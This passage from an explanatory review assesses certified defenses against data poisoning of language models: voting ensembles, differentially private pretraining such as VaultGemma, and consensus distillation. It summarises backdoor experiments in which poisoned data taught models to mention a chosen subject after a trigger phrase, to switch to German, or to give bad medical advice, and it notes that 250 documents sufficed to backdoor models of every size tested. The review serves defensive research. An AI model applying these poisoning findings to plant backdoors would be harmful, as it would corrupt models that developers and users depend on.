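Developers also tune language models on pairs of answers in which annotators have marked one as better. Ghitu and Wicker split a public dataset of such pairs from Anthropic into 20 shards and tuned a separate copy of a model on each. They did this for three open models with one to four billion parameters. With 20 models voting, no certificate can cover more than about ten changes to the training data.

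The table shows the results for OLMo-1B. The harmful targets were the less safe answers from the dataset. In the last row, the model is assumed at each position to have written the harmful answer up to that point.

| Certified property | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token stable, plain vote | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| First token stable, with a run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% |
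| Average number of stable tokens, with a run-off | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Harmful first token impossible | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Average number of tokens before the harmful answer becomes possible | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |

Even with one poisoned example, the stable part of an answer was only about eight tokens long, or roughly half a sentence. Validity held for longer, but only against one wording of each harmful answer. The other two models did worse at nine changes, with a provably excluded first token for 26.2% of prompts on Gemma2-2B and 38.6% on Qwen1.5-4B.

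The collective certificate raised these shares to between 92% and 99%, but the paper's integer program doesn't match its proof. According to the proof, the attacker gains nothing by corrupting a model that already votes for the target. The printed program lets the attacker corrupt only those models, which would make the attack look much weaker than it is. The figures for single prompts are safer to rely on.

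Ghitu and Wicker also ran an actual attack and compared the ensemble with one model tuned on all the data. They altered about 10% of the training pairs so that the model would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?". The attack's success rate was lower against the ensemble for every model and subject. The largest drop was from 47.0% to 1.9%, and for Qwen1.5-4B with immigration as the subject, the rate fell from 40.5% to 2.9%.

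With 10% of the pairs poisoned, every shard contains many poisoned examples, so the certificate guarantees none of this protection. Part of the protection may come from shorter training. Each model in the ensemble trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so it may have learned less of everything, including the backdoor. The comparison measured attack success and how normal the model seemed without the trigger, but not the quality of the answers, so here too the defense's effect on quality is unknown.

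### The pretrained model is assumed to be clean

All these certificates count only poisoned fine-tuning examples. The models in each ensemble start from one pretrained model, which the proofs treat as fixed. If that model contains a backdoor, all 500 models may inherit it. As with a poisoned feature extractor, the attacker's answer could then have a large certified radius.

A clean pretrained model is hard to guarantee because developers pretrain on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and nobody can read that much text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how outsiders could get text into pretraining data by placing it on other people's web pages, if it survives crawling and filtering. Earlier attacks relied on buying expired web addresses or editing Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up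 to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset.

### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both the smallest models and the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. Before these experiments, researchers expressed the threat to pretraining as a percentage of the data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer.

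They found the same pattern for a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, which they planted by continuing to train an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

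These backdoors were simple, and more complex behavior may require more poisoned documents. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply after pretraining, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

Attacks on a model's general quality do depend on the percentage of poisoned data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction $\epsilon$ of the pretraining tokens and measured perplexity on clean text, which rises as predictions get worse. The relative increase approximately followed a power law, $C\epsilon^a$, with a non-integer exponent $a$ that varied with model size and training time. An attacker who wants to make the whole model worse therefore has to supply a share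 of the corpus. Even 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens is 10 billion, whereas the 250 backdoor documents contained about 420,000. This makes backdoors the more urgent case for a certificate.

### What an ensemble would need for pretraining

Suppose a developer wants a DPA certificate against 250 inserted documents. If the winning token loses ties, it needs a lead of at least $2 \times 250 + 1 = 501$ votes. The ensemble therefore needs at least 501 models, and with exactly 501, they would all have to agree on every certified token. If the typical lead were half of the votes, the developer would need 1,002 models.

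If a corpus of 10 trillion tokens were split among 501 models, each would get about 20 billion. Under the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, which Souly and colleagues used, each model would have about one billion parameters, while a single model trained on the whole corpus would have about 500 billion.

The main obstacle is that the small models would be less capable than the large one, and voting can't recover an ability that they all lack. As Halder and colleagues note, a language model's loss falls predictably with more data and more parameters, and each small model has 500 times less of both. Computation is less of an obstacle. Together, the small models have about as many parameters as the large one, so producing one token takes a similar number of operations. Training them would take much less computation, because each token passes through a model 500 times smaller.

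In the fine-tuning tests, 20 models that started from the same pretrained weights often disagreed about the first token. Models that share no training data would probably disagree even more, particularly where several continuations are reasonable.

Certifying only validity does not reduce the number of models needed. An attacker who controls 251 of 501 models can make the ensemble output any token, so tolerating 250 insertions still takes at least 501 models. The Lethal Dose Conjecture suggests that another defense wouldn't do much better. If a capable model needs most of the corpus to learn a task, $N/n$ is close to one, and no defense could tolerate more than a few poisoned documents for that task. The limit would be higher for tasks the model can learn from a small part of the corpus.

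Splitting the training data among a few models might still give useful protection without a proof. If 250 poisoned documents were spread at random over five models, each would get about 50, half the number that failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. An attacker using the same kind of document would need roughly 1,250 to backdoor three of the five. Each model would have 2 trillion tokens to learn from, so it would lose far less ability than under a 501-way split. The DPA certificate for five models covers at most two insertions, so nearly all of this protection would depend on the attacker not finding more efficient poison.

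### Private pretraining

Differential privacy doesn't require splitting the corpus. In *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google pretrained a one-billion-parameter model entirely with DP-SGD, on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier Google model. The new model's privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$.

The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is a smaller unit than a document because long documents fill several sequences. The developers also sampled their better sources more heavily, so one document could appear up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately.

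One poisoned sequence can multiply the probability of any behavior by at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. Suppose a clean model has a one-in-a-million chance of learning some backdoor. Under the group privacy bound, six poisoned sequences could raise this chance to 16%, and with seven the bound exceeds 100%. With 13 sequences, the $\delta$ term alone exceeds 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing, however unlikely the backdoor was to begin with. For 250 sequences, the factor is $e^{500}$, a number with 218 digits.

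Even one poisoned document could use up the guarantee. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, so each would occupy at least two sequences, and seven copies would occupy at least 14.

The tighter analysis of DP-SGD by Saxena and colleagues gives a larger radius. With VaultGemma's batch size, noise and 100,000 steps, their approximation suggests a radius of about 60 sequences for a vote of 90% to 10%. But the certificate applies to a majority vote of many models, each pretrained on the whole corpus with fresh noise, and 60 sequences would still not cover 250 documents.

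The privacy guarantee already reduces accuracy a lot. The table compares VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy: Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model of the same size, and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
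| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Private training also takes more computation. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on batches averaging about 518,000 sequences, so the run processed roughly 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over the corpus.

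VaultGemma may resist poisoning better than the bound implies, as private image classifiers did, but the published tests don't measure this. Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. They detected no memorization, while every earlier Gemma model showed some. This shows that single sequences had little influence. But a differentially private model can still learn patterns that many sequences share, as it must to learn language, and a trigger repeated in 250 documents is such a pattern.

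### Turning the ensemble into one model

Running many models for every token takes a lot of computation, so a developer might train a single "student" model to imitate the ensemble. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Defense via Consensus*. They assume that a developer buys datasets for the same task from several suppliers, and that some of these datasets may be entirely poisoned. They fine-tune one "teacher" model on each dataset, have the teachers jointly write new answers to the training prompts, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on those answers.

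The developer combines the teachers' predictions by a rule that requires agreement. In the simplest version, each token's score is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it. If one teacher has learned to give a token a probability of 90% and another gives it 1%, the score is 1%, before the developer rescales the scores to add up to one. Averaging the two would give 45.5%, which would preserve much of the unwanted behavior. Another version departs from the pretrained model's predictions only where all the teachers do so in the same direction.

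In one test, two teachers learned to end every answer with a joke, but each also learned to begin with a different unwanted word. The student kept the joke in 301 of 320 answers, compared with 305 for the teachers working together, and never produced either word. In another test, all four teachers learned to classify users' requests, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice from the same kind of data. The students gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of the medical answers. They classified 86.4% to 87.5% of the requests correctly, compared with 65.8% for the pretrained model.

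Requiring unanimity discards useful behavior that is missing from one supplier's data. When one of four datasets contained no jokes, the teachers produced none in 128 answers. When Narang and colleagues required only three teachers to agree, a joke appeared in 104 answers. The same rule allowed bad medical advice in 36 of 80 answers when three teachers had learned it. An attacker posing as several suppliers could exploit this. Narang and colleagues did not test suppliers who adapt their data to the agreement rule.

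The results for the student are purely experimental. A voting certificate would carry over to the student only under strict conditions. Poisoned data can affect the student only through the prompts and the ensemble's answers. If the prompts come from a trusted source and every answer is stable for some budget, no attack within that budget can change the student's training set. If training is also deterministic, the attack cannot change the student either, so all of its answers would have that budget as their certified radius.

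The radius would be the smallest among all the tokens in thousands of answers. In the preference-tuning tests with a single poisoned example, the stable part of an answer averaged about eight tokens, so the smallest radius would almost certainly be zero. The developer could allow some answers to change and treat them as poisoned examples in the student's training set, but the student would then need its own certificate. A student trained to choose among 150 tools is more promising, because its training answers are short and the votes on them may be nearly unanimous.

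Narang and colleagues also object that partition certificates count poisoned examples. A dishonest supplier can corrupt every example it delivers, so a budget of a few hundred examples does not describe the threat. A developer could instead put each supplier's data in its own shard, so that the certificate counts suppliers. But with four suppliers, if ties count against the winning prediction, the certificate could cover at most one dishonest supplier, and only when the models trained on the four shards all agree.

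### The case for and against

The case for optimism starts with fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker certified a 500-member tool-calling ensemble after less than two hours of training on one GPU. They note that running the members in parallel would bring the time per answer back to 0.3 seconds. A radius of 249 is also on the scale of real attacks, since Souly and colleagues cite a study in which as few as 100 poisoned examples corrupted an instruction-tuned model. If pretrained models become better at learning from a few examples, developers can use more shards and certify larger radii without any new mathematics.

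Some doubt that certificates will scale because ensembles require so much computation, a problem that *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* also raises. Running 500 models in parallel shortens the wait, but each tool call would still use about 500 times as much computation as one from a single model. Sharing layers saves computation, but it lowered accuracy from 67% to 54% in the tool-calling test. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) adds that many common defenses don't suit particular uses, because attackers can target anything from generated code to factual claims. A validity certificate has the same difficulty, since the developer must list the harmful outputs in advance.

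A developer can limit the amount of untrusted training data by letting the model look up documents when it answers, but those documents can also be poisoned. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how far poisoned documents can shift the combined numerical representation of the retrieved texts. With 20% of those texts poisoned, the method held attack success to 1% with 71% accuracy on a set of search questions. The bound does not cover poisoned training data.

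The strongest objection is that the certificate does not cover what the model learned in pretraining. A hundred examples are enough to teach a pretrained model a new task because it has already learned language, and much else, from trillions of tokens. Splitting the fine-tuning data into hundreds of shards depends on this prior knowledge. A developer could reduce this dependence by pretraining on a smaller, vetted corpus and using certified fine-tuning for the untrusted data, but the resulting model would know less, and someone would have to vet billions of tokens.
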